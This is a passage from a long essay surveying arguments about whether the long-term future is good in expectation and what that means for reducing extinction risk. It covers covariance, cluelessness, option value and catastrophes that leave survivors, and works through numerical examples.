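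*s* depends on the ratio between the risks in different worlds, not on the absolute level of risk. If a peaceful world is worth +100 and a violent one −100, preventing war does harm if war is more than about 2.3 times as likely in the violent world. If the violent world is worth +20 instead, prevention isn't harmful at any ratio. So whether prevention does good or harm depends heavily on whether violent futures are worse than nothing, and nothing in the thread settles that. It would be rash to oppose preventing nuclear war on this basis, especially as a war would also kill people alive now.

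The weaker conclusion is much safer. Anyone who multiplies a fall in the risk of war by the average value of the future is assuming that the covariance is zero, which is as much a guess as any other figure. Nobody knows how large the covariance is, but for catastrophes that people cause, it seems more likely than not to be negative, because the faults that bring a civilisation close to catastrophe will often harm its future in other ways too.

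### Is the decision to help a sign of a good future?

In the post, Trammell asked whether people who choose to work on existential risk should treat their own choice as evidence about the future. A commenter thought they should, because if people now choose to limit the damage that malicious actors do, that is some reason to expect others to do the same later. Trammell didn't take a side because he feared starting "a big decision theory debate", but he later explained to a reader where the disagreement lies.

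Under *causal decision theory*, people should judge an act only by what it causes. Under *evidential decision theory*, they should choose the act they would be gladdest to learn they had performed, which means also counting whatever the act is evidence of. The two theories usually lead to the same choice, but they can lead to different choices when an act does harm but is a sign of something good.

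If the world has a 70% chance of being peaceful, the expected value of the future, allowing for the chance that war destroys the world, is 44.6 without the programme that halves the risk of war and 42.3 with it. The programme causes an expected loss of 2.3, so it is the worse choice under causal decision theory. But a society that organises to prevent war may be more likely to be peaceful. If the chance of living in a peaceful world is 71% when the programme goes ahead and 69% when it does not, the expected value is about 44.2 with the programme and 42.8 without it. This difference of two percentage points is enough to make the programme the better choice under evidential decision theory.

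A causal decision theorist will object that the programme makes nobody more peaceful, so starting it because that would be evidence that people are peaceful is like buying an expensive car because rich people own them. Evidential decision theorists answer that an agent should prefer the act that gives the most reason to expect a good future. A single donor's choice provides only very slight evidence about human nature, but it also has only a very slight effect on the risk of war, so the evidence might matter even at that scale.

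Trammell's main argument does not depend on the answer. Gloor suspected something "a bit fishy" in thinking only about the worlds where one's own contribution is decisive, and linked this to evidential reasoning. The derivation of *s* removes most of this suspicion, because it adds up the programme's effects over every kind of world. Worlds where war was never coming add nothing to the sum, since the programme has no effect there. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the figure of −62.

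### Why making people more cooperative tends to save good worlds

Much work on existential risk reduces the risk of disasters only indirectly. For example, it may try to make people less hostile in the hope that fewer wars will follow. In the post, Trammell asked how far the success of these earlier steps should count as evidence that the saved world would go on to do well. He answered in the comments, after a reader recommended *moral circle expansion*, the attempt to widen the range of beings whose interests people take seriously. Trammell wrote that if this attempt really succeeds, there will be fewer wars. Because it lowers the risk only by succeeding in other ways, he wrote, "it disproportionately saves 'good worlds' in the end".

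Suppose that people in half of the violent worlds (15% of all worlds) would respond to such an effort, and that it would change nothing in the other half. Where it works, it makes a violent world peaceful, which lowers the risk of war from 20% to 2% and raises the value of the future from −100 to +100. The overall risk of war falls by 0.15 × 0.18 = 0.027. Every world that the effort saves has become peaceful, so *s* is +100. With *c* at zero, the direct gain is 0.027 × 100 = +2.7.

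There is also a large side effect. Four in five of the responsive worlds would have avoided war anyway, and their futures improve by 200 each, which adds 0.15 × 0.8 × 200 = +24. In the formula from the first section,

gain = 0.027 × (100 − 0) + 24 = +26.7.

About nine-tenths of the benefit has nothing to do with extinction. No real effort would be certain to reform half of all violent worlds, but a smaller chance of success would reduce both parts of the benefit by the same factor, so their proportions wouldn't change. In the same worlds, a safeguard that halves the risk of war without changing anybody instead produces an expected loss of 2.3.

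MacAskill and Trammell later described a related asymmetry. Success in preventing a catastrophe is evidence that the world was doing badly, which lowers the expected quality of its future. They saw no strong argument that success in improving the future is evidence of a lower chance of survival. Someone who worries about saving a world with a poor future therefore has a reason to prefer work that makes the world both safer and better.

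The advantage depends on what kind of cooperation people learn. Governments might stop threatening each other but remain indifferent to everyone outside their agreement. Such a world would avoid war but could still have a terrible future for animals, digital minds or subject peoples. In the example, *s* is +100 only because the change that prevents the war also makes the future good. A programme that teaches rivals to share power among themselves may prevent the war without making the future good.

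## 2018 to 2025: attempts to tell whether the future is good in expectation

Trammell's argument depends on how good the future would be in different kinds of world, which he left open. From 2018 onwards, several people tried to estimate *F*, the average value of the future across all those kinds of world. They disagree about its sign, and those writing most recently doubt that it has one.

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, split the problem into three parts. For each coming century *t*, let *P* be the chance that humanity survives that long, *N* the number of beings who would then matter morally, and *Q* the average value of their lives. The value of the future is the sum over all centuries:

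**V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)**

Neither *P* nor *N* can be negative, so the sign depends on *Q*, which Bostrom's sums took for granted.

The future can be bad in expectation even if average *Q* is positive. Sittler assumes in his formula that a future's quality does not depend on its size, which he admits is a simplification. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with a trillion lives worth +5 each and one with ten trillion lives worth −1 each. Average quality is +2, but the expected total is (5 − 10) / 2 = −2.5 trillion. The expected total therefore depends most on the quality of life in the largest futures, which people know least about. Sittler wrote that if nobody can reliably improve those futures, people must guess whether the future is good or bad in expectation and act on that guess, "a decision with astronomical stakes based on very little evidence".

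### Extrapolating from today's humans and animals

Brauner and Grosse-Holz began by imagining that civilisation spreads through space more or less as it is now. They adopted the total view and counted animals as well as people. For every human there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, about 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders.

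They judged that most human lives are good, because people in surveys report more positive than negative emotions and few people kill themselves. They added that people may value a life that contains more suffering than happiness, and that the misery of the worst off may be intense enough to outweigh everyone else's contentment. About 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, probably in conditions that make their lives bad. It is harder to judge whether wild animals have good lives, but many small species produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon die painfully.

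The total then depends on how much a small animal counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model gave the future a positive value when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but a negative value when they used the square root of that number. Suppose, for example, that a human has a million times as many neurons as an insect, that there are 100,000 insects per human, and that each insect's life is as bad as a human life is good. If each human life counts as +1, the insects subtract 0.1 per human when weighted by neuron count, because each insect has a millionth of a human's weight. They subtract 100 when weighted by the square root, because each then has a thousandth of a human's weight.

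Both rules stand in for degree of consciousness, which nobody knows how to measure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz said that changing other low-confidence assumptions could flip the sign again. They also doubted that today's proportions will last. Two centuries of industrial history are a poor guide to hundreds of millions of years, factory farming may end, and settlers need not take wild animals with them.

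### What powerful agents will want

Their other argument, which does not require today's world to continue, compares what future agents will want with what people now would want after long and well-informed reflection. Future agents' preferences may be *parallel* to these considered preferences, *anti-parallel* (the agents want exactly what people now would find bad) or *orthogonal* (the agents want something else). If happiness is what matters on reflection, agents who want happy minds have parallel preferences, agents who want miserable minds have anti-parallel ones, and agents who want to cover planets with monuments have orthogonal ones.

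Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that anti-parallel preferences would be rare. There are so many possible things to want that a randomly drifting civilisation is much more likely to end up with unrelated goals than with exactly opposite ones. They also expected a civilisation that reflects carefully to tend towards parallel goals, since it will have more knowledge and time to think. Future civilisations would then deliberately use powerful technology for good far more often than for harm.

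This reasoning covers only intended effects, but orthogonal goals can have terrible side effects. People built factory farms because they wanted cheap meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer. Suppose 30% of futures have parallel goals and are worth +100, 1% have anti-parallel goals and are worth −100, and the remaining 69% have orthogonal goals. If the orthogonal futures are worth nothing, *F* is +29. If their side effects make them worth −50, *F* is −5.5, even though parallel goals are 30 times as likely as anti-parallel ones.

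Sittler argued that whoever controls the future will probably have a good life, because they could change or end a bad one. He expected most bad lives to belong to powerless beings, harmed as a side effect of others pursuing their own goals. His present-day example was the 65 billion chickens that people killed for meat in 2016, many of them bred to grow so fast that their legs were deformed. Selfish rulers would cause suffering on this scale only if it were useful to them, and Sittler left open how often it would be.

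Brauner and Grosse-Holz expected that powerless beings might include vast numbers of digital minds, built as workers or for experiments. They did not know whether these minds would be happy by default. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure in animals, but it would not have shaped designed minds in the same way. They had more hope that altruists might create minds in order to make them happy. Minds designed for happiness would produce far more happiness per unit of resources than working minds would produce suffering, so a few altruists might outweigh a great deal of suffering caused by neglect. They concluded that *F* is positive on a majority, though not an overwhelming majority, of views that value welfare.

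Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written at length on reducing suffering, replied to them in 2021. He agreed that future people will probably know more about ethics, but argued that this suggests only that they will make better choices than people would now, and the future could still be bad. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. People may find it even harder to sympathise with digital minds than with animals.

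DiGiovanni also thought the pair had overestimated the ratio of future agents' spending on altruistic aims to their spending on opposite ones. They had assumed 40 to 1, and he thought no one could justify more than 10 to 1. Whether this difference matters depends on the moral weight of suffering. If a dollar spent on causing suffering does 20 times as much harm as a dollar spent on happiness does good, the good outweighs the harm at 40 to 1 but not at 10 to 1.

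### How much happiness can make up for suffering

DiGiovanni's main objection was to the total view itself. On that view, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described a worse version, the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, in which the larger population also includes a great many people living in pure misery.

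Suppose one world has 10 billion people whose lives contain no suffering and are worth +100 each, for a total of 10¹². A second world has 100 billion people in torment, at −100 each, for a total of −10¹³. It also has 1.2 × 10¹⁵ people whose lives are worth +0.01 each, perhaps because they hear pleasant background music and feel nothing else. These people add 1.2 × 10¹³, so on the total view the second world is worth 2 × 10¹², twice as much as the first.

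DiGiovanni found this unacceptable. He proposed that a world where everyone is extremely happy and nobody suffers cannot be worse than one that contains any number of people who experience only extreme suffering, however many barely happy people it also contains. Giving suffering extra weight does not satisfy this principle, because if suffering counts ten times as much, about ten times as many barely happy people can still make the second world better. The principle requires the stronger view that no amount of happiness makes up for sufficiently intense suffering. Philosophers call this kind of priority *lexical* because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

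On a lexical view, *F* is almost certainly negative, even if most future agents are kind. A future with a trillion blissful lives and a thousand lives of agony would be worse than an empty universe, and a civilisation that spreads across galaxies is very unlikely to avoid every case of agony.

Lexical views have their own repugnant results. Most people would agree that a mild reduction in the severity of a pain is outweighed if many more people suffer it. Repeating this step often enough leads from torture to pinpricks, so anyone who denies that enough pinpricks are worse than torture must reject one of the steps, however small. DiGiovanni replied that similar steps lead from a guaranteed benefit to a minuscule chance of an enormous one, and people often reject that conclusion.

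Each side can also explain away the other's intuitions. Nobody can properly imagine the happiness of a trillion people, which may be why it seems too little to outweigh torture. But a species whose members thought that life was not worth its suffering would have died out, so evolution may have made people too willing to accept suffering. DiGiovanni didn't claim to have settled the matter. Arrhenius proved that five principles, each very hard to deny, cannot all be true, so every view in population ethics has to reject at least one. This is a good reason to be uncertain about which view is right, but probabilities alone are not enough to average the views. Someone who gives the total view a 90% chance and a lexical view a 10% chance still needs an exchange rate between them, which a lexical view does not supply.

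### Whether bad outcomes are easier to produce

DiGiovanni also offered an argument for people who reject suffering-focused views. Many of them think *value is complex*, meaning that a very good life or world needs many things together, such as knowledge, friendship, freedom and variety as well as pleasure. They would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them only pleasant experiences. Suffering doesn't seem to need such a combination to be very bad. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compared a world of intense but mindless pleasure, which may be good but not very good, with a world of intense pain, which is terrible.

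If so, most futures that fall short of the ideal will miss much of the value and still contain suffering. If a flourishing future needs ten things to go right, each with an independent 80% chance, it has only about an 11% chance of happening. If it is worth +100, the expected value is negative whenever the other futures are worse than about −12 on average. DiGiovanni accepted that the rare successes might be good enough to keep the expected value positive.

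The argument doesn't work against hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain matter, because on their view pleasure is as simple as pain. It also assumes that partial success has little value. If a future with nine of the ten things is nearly as good as one with all ten, complexity does little to lower the future's expected value.

A positive *F* therefore requires that happiness can outweigh even extreme suffering at a fairly ordinary rate, that good aims will outnumber bad ones, and that good aims will shape the future more than the side effects of indifference do. A negative *F* follows from a lexical view with very few assumptions about the future. Without a lexical view, a pessimist has to expect neglect on a large scale, or think that value is fragile and suffering is not. The optimist needs more premises, but none is as controversial as lexical priority.

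### Anthis's scores

Anthis thought that earlier writers had considered too few arguments, so his 2022 essay lists 23. Six suggest that the future will be good, including past progress, people's tendency to want good things, and the benefits of cooperation. Six suggest that it will be bad, including humanity's record of cruelty and the possibility that an agent will threaten to create suffering minds to extort resources from a rival. The other eleven, such as the complexity of value and the nature of digital minds, could count either way.

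Anthis gave each argument a positive or negative score and combined the scores by several methods. On a linear scale, a score of 6 counts twice as much as a score of 3, while on a logarithmic scale each extra point multiplies the weight, so a few high-scoring arguments largely determine the total. Across these methods, and using other people's scores as well as his own, the total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive.

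These percentages show how often a way of adding up subjective scores gave a particular result, not how likely the future is to be bad. Some of the scores also measure something other than *F*. For example, one of the 23 entries is the value of what would happen without human expansion, including what aliens or a misaligned AI might do. In the formula this belongs to *c*, so the total mixes the value of survival with the value of the alternative.

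In the comments, a reader called Mauricio objected that the list counts some evidence twice, because it scores past atrocities and also their causes, such as selfishness and failures to cooperate. When Mauricio corrected for this and for other weaknesses, the result was much more optimistic. Anthis replied that he had divided the evidence between categories. If a war was worth −8 in total, and historical harm explained 75% of it and harmful intentions 25%, he would put −6 under historical harm and −2 under harmful intentions. The two then more or less agreed on the method but still disagreed on the scores.

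Dividing evidence like this prevents double counting only if people can tell how much of a war each category explains. Anthis's treatment of factory farming shows how hard that is, because it includes two fair descriptions that support opposite scores. He notes under good intentions that the suffering is arguably unintended, and under bad intentions that people could end factory farming but choose not to.

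Another reader, Jamie Harris, had leaned towards a weakly positive future and moved closer to zero after going through the list. At a meetup where Anthis presented the work, the average total was about −10 on his scale. Anthis acknowledged that the totals easily change sign, and concluded only that *F* is not highly positive. The scores are a useful record of disagreement among a small group of people who had thought about the question, but weak evidence about the future.

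### Zero, or no answer

People may be unable to tell whether the future is good in expectation. Kruus collected evidence that forecasts soon become useless. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic predictions approached chance after about five years, while arguments for preventing extinction depend on lives being good for 100 million years or more. Kruus also used the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict future knowledge because predicting it would mean already having it.

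Kruus derived from this a position called *strong axiological cluelessness*, which is complete ignorance about how good or bad the distant future will be. If so, every possible utopia has an equally plausible dystopia, and *F* is zero. Preventing extinction would still save the eight billion people now alive, who have perhaps 50 more years each, or 4 × 10¹¹ years of life in total.

A slight departure from even odds changes the result completely. Suppose the future holds 10¹⁶ years of life and has a 50.1% chance of being wholly good and a 49.9% chance of being equally bad. The expected surplus is 2 × 10¹³ good years, fifty times what people alive today stand to lose. In Kruus's model, a 50.1% chance that the life saved would be mostly good was enough to make work against engineered pandemics competitive with the best global health charities. No evidence about the distant future can show whether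 the chance of a good outcome is 50.1% or 49.9%.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, drew a more radical conclusion. He argued that people face *unawareness*, which is worse than ordinary uncertainty because many possible outcomes have never occurred to anyone, and people understand the rest only in outline. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers a huge variety of futures, some much worse than others.

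*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a later summary, sets out the argument in three premises. First, someone who prefers an act because its total consequences are better needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher. Second, if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason. Third, everyone's understanding of consequences across the whole universe is that coarse. It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial altruistic grounds.

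On this view, an expected value should be a range rather than a single number, because there are many reasonable ways of filling in the missing details. One act is better than another only if it does better under every reasonable way of filling them in, a rule called *maximality*. If reasonable estimates of *F* run from −1,000 to +1,500, *F* has no determinate sign, and summarising the range by its midpoint of +250 would be arbitrary.

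DiGiovanni rejects the idea that unknown good and bad effects cancel out. Not knowing whether their net effect is good or bad is no reason to think it is exactly zero, and discovering one new consideration would upset such a balance. If *F* is exactly zero, as Kruus suggests, saving eight billion people is enough to make preventing extinction worthwhile. But if *F* could reasonably be anything between −10¹⁶ and +10¹⁶ years of good life, adding the 4 × 10¹¹ years from saving those people barely changes either end of the range, and the sign of the total remains unclear.

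An obvious objection is that the argument proves too much, since people cannot foresee all the effects of everyday choices either. DiGiovanni answers that people understand the mechanisms relevant to everyday choices fairly well and have a record of success with them, whereas new considerations have repeatedly overturned conclusions about the far future. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, accepts that there is a difference but finds it unclear where the line falls between decisions that people understand well enough to trust their best guess and decisions where they must suspend judgement. Some cases can be clear even if the line is vague, so Buhler's objection alone doesn't show that people understand *F* well enough to trust their best guess about it.

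### The best replies

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for critiques of the argument. Elliott Thornley's essay won first place out of 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Most interestingly, he accepts that expected values are ranges and shows that some preferences are still justified.

Imagine that there are only two reasonable ways to estimate the future, one optimistic and one pessimistic, and three possible acts:

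| Act | Value on the optimistic estimate | Value on the pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −10 |
| B | −10 | +10 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 0 | 0 |

None of A, B and C beats another on both estimates, so maximality cannot rank them. But tossing a coin between A and B is better than C on both. Someone who accepts ranges of expected value should therefore prefer the coin toss to C, which contradicts DiGiovanni's conclusion that no such preference is ever justified. Thornley then recommended avoiding acts like C, which are not best on any estimate, and choosing an act that is uniquely best on at least one.

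Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, found the argument "really neat" but wasn't persuaded by the recommendation. An act that is best on one estimate may be disastrous on another, as A and B are here. Clifton also doubted that people could identify acts like C in real life or that they must prefer to randomise. If A is preventing extinction and B is spending the money on something else, Thornley has shown how to rule out C but not whether A is better than B.

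Magnus Vinding's essay, which shared second place, addresses that comparison more directly. Vinding objected that under maximality a single dissenting estimate can turn a clear preference into no preference. He suggested using degrees of preference instead. One version divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If survival is worth between −900 and +1,100 and extinction is worth exactly 0, the result is 100 / 1,000 = 0.1, a slight preference for survival.

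Clifton worried that nobody knows where such ranges begin and end. If the lower end is −1,200 instead of −900, the midpoint falls to −50 and the preference reverses. Vinding's method therefore needs the same kind of judgement that made a single estimate of *F* seem arbitrary. The three judges, who included DiGiovanni, said the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

Thornley's example refutes the claim that impartial altruists can never justify a preference. The narrower claim, that nobody can justify a view on whether *F* is positive or negative, has withstood objections much better. People who reject this narrower claim can still act on their best guess, but the estimates since 2018 give little reason to think that other careful people would share that guess.

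### Preventing extinction when the sign of *F* is unknown

Suppose an averted catastrophe would have left an empty universe and was equally likely in all kinds of world. The gain from preventing it is then *d* × *F* + *q*. If *F* has no determinate sign, neither does the gain, and a small side effect cannot settle it. This doesn't support people who would welcome extinction, because their conclusion requires the gain to be determinately negative. DiGiovanni had already argued in 2021 against trying to raise the risk of extinction, partly because doing so might cause other catastrophes and would betray people with different values.

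DiGiovanni says that people who are clueless about the total consequences of their actions still have reason to follow rules such as honesty and to act on virtues such as compassion. Some philosophers also favour *bracketing*, which means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. Someone who brackets the far future can support preventing a pandemic because it would kill people alive today, but then extinction has no special importance beyond the number of deaths.

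The values *s* and *c* may also be comparable when their signs are unknown. Suppose that reasonable estimates of *s* run from −100 to +100, but that *c* is 5 points lower than *s* on every estimate, perhaps because whatever replaces humanity would have the same faults and a few more. Then *s* − *c* is always +5, and preventing extinction is good even though nobody can tell whether survival is good. DiGiovanni would doubt that anyone knows enough to be sure of the 5 points. But whether *s* is higher than *c* is a narrower question than whether the whole future is good, and any error that affects both equally cancels out.

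The same applies to a comparison between catastrophes. In the example of peaceful and violent worlds, 70% of the worlds saved from an asteroid are peaceful, but only 19% of the worlds saved by halving the risk of war are. If both catastrophes leave an empty universe, cutting the risk of an asteroid impact by one percentage point is better than cutting the risk of war by the same amount, as long as peaceful futures are better than violent ones, even if both are bad.

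## 2018 to 2023: reasons to reduce extinction risk that do not need a good future

People who cannot tell whether the future will be good may still want humanity to survive long enough to find out. Extinction is permanent, but survivors can still decide against settling space if they conclude that it would do harm. *Option value* is the benefit of keeping such a choice open for people who will know more. Rozendal's 2019 thesis criticises this argument and quotes two early versions of it. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that as long as humanity exists, it can still let itself die out.

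Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that a perfect estimate of *F* or *s* would already include option value, because it would allow for the chance that people change course. They discuss option value separately because it is easy to overlook. It is a reason to raise an estimate that left it out, but adding it to an estimate that already includes it would count it twice.

### What later generations would need

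Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the decision whether to settle space. Leaving it to later generations helps only if those generations would decide better than people could now. They might have better values, understand more clearly what settlement would be like, or be more willing and able to act on moral reasons. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that knowledge, rationality and coordination would probably improve, and that values and unselfishness would improve in a considerable fraction of futures.

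However, a civilisation would need more than modest progress to refrain from settling space. It would have to recognise that settlement was harmful, care about the harm, resist strong economic incentives to settle, and stop every group within it from leaving, since one group could begin settlement alone.

The pair modelled these considerations and put option value at 0.07, in arbitrary units, when the value of the future had a 90% range of −0.9 to +0.9. If the possible values formed a bell curve around zero with the same range, the maximum option value would be about 0.22, which would require descendants to foresee and prevent every bad future. The modelled figure is roughly a third of that. An extra 0.07 could turn a slightly negative estimate of the future into a positive one, but it would make little difference to someone whose estimate was −0.3.

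### Who would be in charge of a bad future

The main objection is that people who would stop a bad future are unlikely to be in charge of one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz raised it themselves, with an example in a footnote. They imagined being unsure whether they would accept a suffering-focused view after careful reflection, or a balanced view that also values creating happiness. They were also unsure whether indifferent or good agents would control the future. The value of settling space in each case, in made-up numbers, is:

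| View accepted on reflection | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | +100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good agents who accepted the suffering-focused view would decide not to settle space, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. Option value is therefore 2.5, but the future is still bad in expectation. If indifferent agents could also be relied on to stop whenever settlement was harmful, the average would be +25 and option value would be 28.75. The objection therefore removes more than nine-tenths of the option value.

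In this example, option value changes the expected value of the future from negative to positive only if the chance that good agents are in control is between about 51% and 54%. Below that range the expected value is negative even with the option, and above it the expected value is positive without the option.

Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, made the same objection on behalf of people mainly concerned with preventing suffering. Gloor argued that if thoughtful altruists who are willing to change their minds end up in control, they will already have averted most bad futures. Gloor expected most future suffering to occur if events pass a point of no return and compassionate people lose control. Preventing extinction and leaving moral philosophy to later generations would mean acting on suffering-focused ethics "in precisely the one instance where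 it is least needed".

Rozendal sorted possible descendants by whether they would be able to change course and whether they would want to. Option value exists only in futures where both are true, and those futures are the most likely to go well anyway. Even then, deliberate extinction would make sense only if our descendants had no better way to improve matters. A small group with the power to end humanity might also misuse it, even when the future looked excellent.

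A forum post from 2023, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, brought these criticisms together. It also quotes DiGiovanni's point that people may lose the choice if they begin to settle space before they have reflected properly, because the distances between settlements could make it very hard for them to agree afterwards. The post recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, and explicitly does not recommend raising the risk of extinction.

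One commenter on the post doubted that even a reflective humanity would choose well. Many people believe in harsh retribution, or would accept an enormous risk of suffering for an enormous benefit, and long reflection might not change those values. The commenter compared such people to machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips and pause to consider whether the paperclips should be green or blue. Keeping options open is most useful to whoever chooses later, and humanity may choose very differently from any particular person who helped save it.

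These criticisms are strong, but they depend on the −10 in the table. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that good agents would settle space fairly harmlessly, even by suffering-focused standards. On a stricter suffering-focused view, even settlement by kind people could be terrible. If the −10 becomes −80, option value rises from 2.5 to 20, and it reverses the judgement when the chance of good agents is between about 51% and 84%. Survival is then worth much more to someone who trusts future people but doesn't know which moral view is right. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly noted that option value is high when the uncertainty is mainly moral. Leaving the decision to future people achieves nothing if the worry is that they won't be altruistic.

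Gloor also accepted that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important. Later generations may discover considerations nobody has thought of yet, and some risks of suffering will remain even after long reflection. He denied only that this makes reducing extinction risk a top priority for people who think creating happiness probably doesn't matter much.

Trammell's argument makes option value an even weaker reason to prevent catastrophes such as war, which mostly threaten violent worlds. If peaceful worlds are more likely to end up with good agents in control, option value is a stronger reason to prevent asteroid impacts than war, because asteroids threaten peaceful and violent worlds alike.

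Option value is not a convincing reason to reduce extinction risk for someone who is certain that settling space would be harmful however people did it. On that view, the best later generations could do is stay on Earth, which in the long run is no better than an empty universe unless life on Earth is itself worth having. Option value can still be a reason for someone who thinks the future is bad on average but that some futures would be good, because good agents would prevent some of the bad futures and keep the good ones.

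### Catastrophes that leave survivors

An argument from side effects is weakened less by certainty that settlement is harmful, because it needs only that some bad futures are worse than others. Tomasik had applied an early version to nuclear war. Brauner and Grosse-Holz extended it to large epidemics and runaway climate change, which are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people and bring down societies than to kill everyone. Work against these risks therefore also prevents catastrophes from which humanity would recover.

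Humanity might recover from a catastrophe but end up on a worse course. Countries short of resources or at war might race to build powerful AI and make mistakes that nobody could later correct. Societies might become less open and care less about the welfare of others. Drawing on Beckstead, the pair argued that social progress is now unusually promising by historical standards. Since people barely understand what drives it, they cannot be confident that it would resume after an interruption.

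The pair roughly estimated that the long-term benefit of preventing these lesser catastrophes is about 50% of the benefit of avoiding extinction. For an optimist who values the saved world at +1, this raises the value of the work from 1 to 1.5 per unit of risk removed. If the side effect is also worth +0.5 to a pessimist, the work is worth +0.2 if they value the saved world at −0.3, but −0.5 if they value it at −1. On these numbers, side effects outweigh a mildly bad future but not a terrible one. However, the estimate is little more than a guess, and a pessimist may have reason to choose another figure.

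Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expected efforts to reduce extinction risk to make the world more cooperative. Most extinction risk comes from technologies that would let a single person or state start a catastrophe, so reducing it requires countries to coordinate. Even a narrow programme, such as monitoring for dangerous pathogens, may make people feel less threatened by bioterrorism and so make the world more stable. A calmer and better coordinated society should handle other dangerous technologies more carefully and be less likely to end up in a future shaped by war. But the pair admitted that these effects are probably smaller and less certain for narrow programmes than for broad efforts to promote peace.

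#### How often people would survive

Rozendal found that the argument depends on how much more common survivable disasters are than fatal ones. The thesis distinguishes three outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation followed by recovery, and a disruption of global systems without collapse. Rozendal saw no good reason to expect a rebuilt civilisation to be much better or worse than the present one, because it is hard to identify moments when history clearly went right or wrong. Disruption seemed more clearly harmful, because a random shock is more likely to make the world worse if there are more ways for it to get worse than better.

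Small disasters are usually more common than large ones, as with storms and hurricanes. Rozendal considered two models. In the first, which follows this pattern, disruption is 10 or 100 times as likely as collapse with recovery, which is 10 or 100 times as likely as extinction, so disruption is between 100 and 10,000 times as likely as extinction. In the second, the three outcomes have similar probabilities because civilisation is fragile. A shock either does little or causes complete collapse, and survivors may fail to rebuild because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone.

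In Tomasik's example, with its arithmetic corrected, the benefits and harms of work to reduce extinction risk balance when there are 8 survivable disasters for every one that causes extinction. Rozendal gives two models without choosing between them. The ratio is far above 8 in the first and well below it in the second. Someone who expects a bad future should therefore welcome such work if the first model is right, but may have reason to oppose it if the second is.

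#### Whether a rebuilt civilisation would be worse

Gloor compared the same effects from a suffering-focused point of view and was less hopeful. After talking to researchers who had studied recovery from collapse, he thought that a large catastrophe caused by biotechnology or nuclear war had about an 80–93% chance of only delaying the settlement of space. A delay of less than millions of years hardly matters on a cosmic scale. He estimated that preventing all such catastrophes would make settlement 10–20% more likely, which is bad if settlement is bad. But a civilisation that had been through such a catastrophe might have worse values and more arms races. Gloor tentatively judged that avoiding this would not outweigh the extra chance of settlement.

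This judgement implies a limit on how much worse the rebuilt civilisation can be. Suppose settlement by the present civilisation has a value of −1, and settlement after a collapse is worse by a fraction *h*. If a catastrophe has an 85% chance of only delaying settlement, the expected value after it is −0.85 × (1 + *h*). Preventing the catastrophe is better if that value is below −1, which requires *h* to be greater than about 18%. For Gloor's range of 80–93%, the threshold falls from 25% to about 8%. These are not large differences between two civilisations, and Gloor thought it more likely than not that things would be worse after recovery, so the comparison could easily go the other way, as he acknowledged.

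Rozendal noted that Gloor's comparison leaves out disruption without collapse. Including it strengthens the case for prevention, because a war or pandemic that disrupts the world but does not stop technological progress may make the future worse without making settlement less likely.

The value of the work also depends on which risk it reduces and how. Gloor was most worried about measures that only help people rebuild after a collapse, because they make space settlement more likely in the worlds where he expected it to be worse. Preventing the collapse avoids that problem. Like Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Gloor treated AI separately, because a misaligned AI is more likely to kill everyone than to leave survivors and may itself settle space.

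Tomasik's own doubts about the argument grew. In a later statement that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, he said that some risks, such as malicious biotechnology, seem to have a considerable chance of causing complete extinction compared with their chance of causing only "mayhem and conflict". He therefore stopped supporting work on existential risks other than AI.

#### Pursuing the benefits directly

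DiGiovanni replied to Brauner and Grosse-Holz in 2021 that people who want these side effects should pursue them directly. Someone who cares about cooperation can work on cooperation, and someone who fears a damaged civilisation can work on the catastrophes most likely to cause one. But people who specialise in extinction often concentrate on the risks most likely to kill everybody, which have the fewest survivable versions. A programme designed for the rare pandemic that would kill everybody is therefore hard to defend by pointing out that pandemics usually leave survivors.

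DiGiovanni granted that better coordination adds to the value of work on extinction risk, so the reply is mainly about priorities. A programme can be worthwhile because of its side effects even if another programme produces the same effects more cheaply. The reply is more damaging for someone who thinks survival is bad. If work on peace can produce most of the side effects with a smaller increase in the chance of survival, a pessimist has no reason to choose work on extinction risk instead.

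Brauner and Grosse-Holz tested their conclusion against the most sceptical outlook they could construct, that of someone who gives suffering far more weight than happiness, does not expect to change their mind, and has values that many thoughtful people would oppose. They thought targeted work on extinction risk would look "somewhat unexciting or neutral" to such a person, with great uncertainty, and that side effects would be the most important point in its favour.

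### The lives of people alive today

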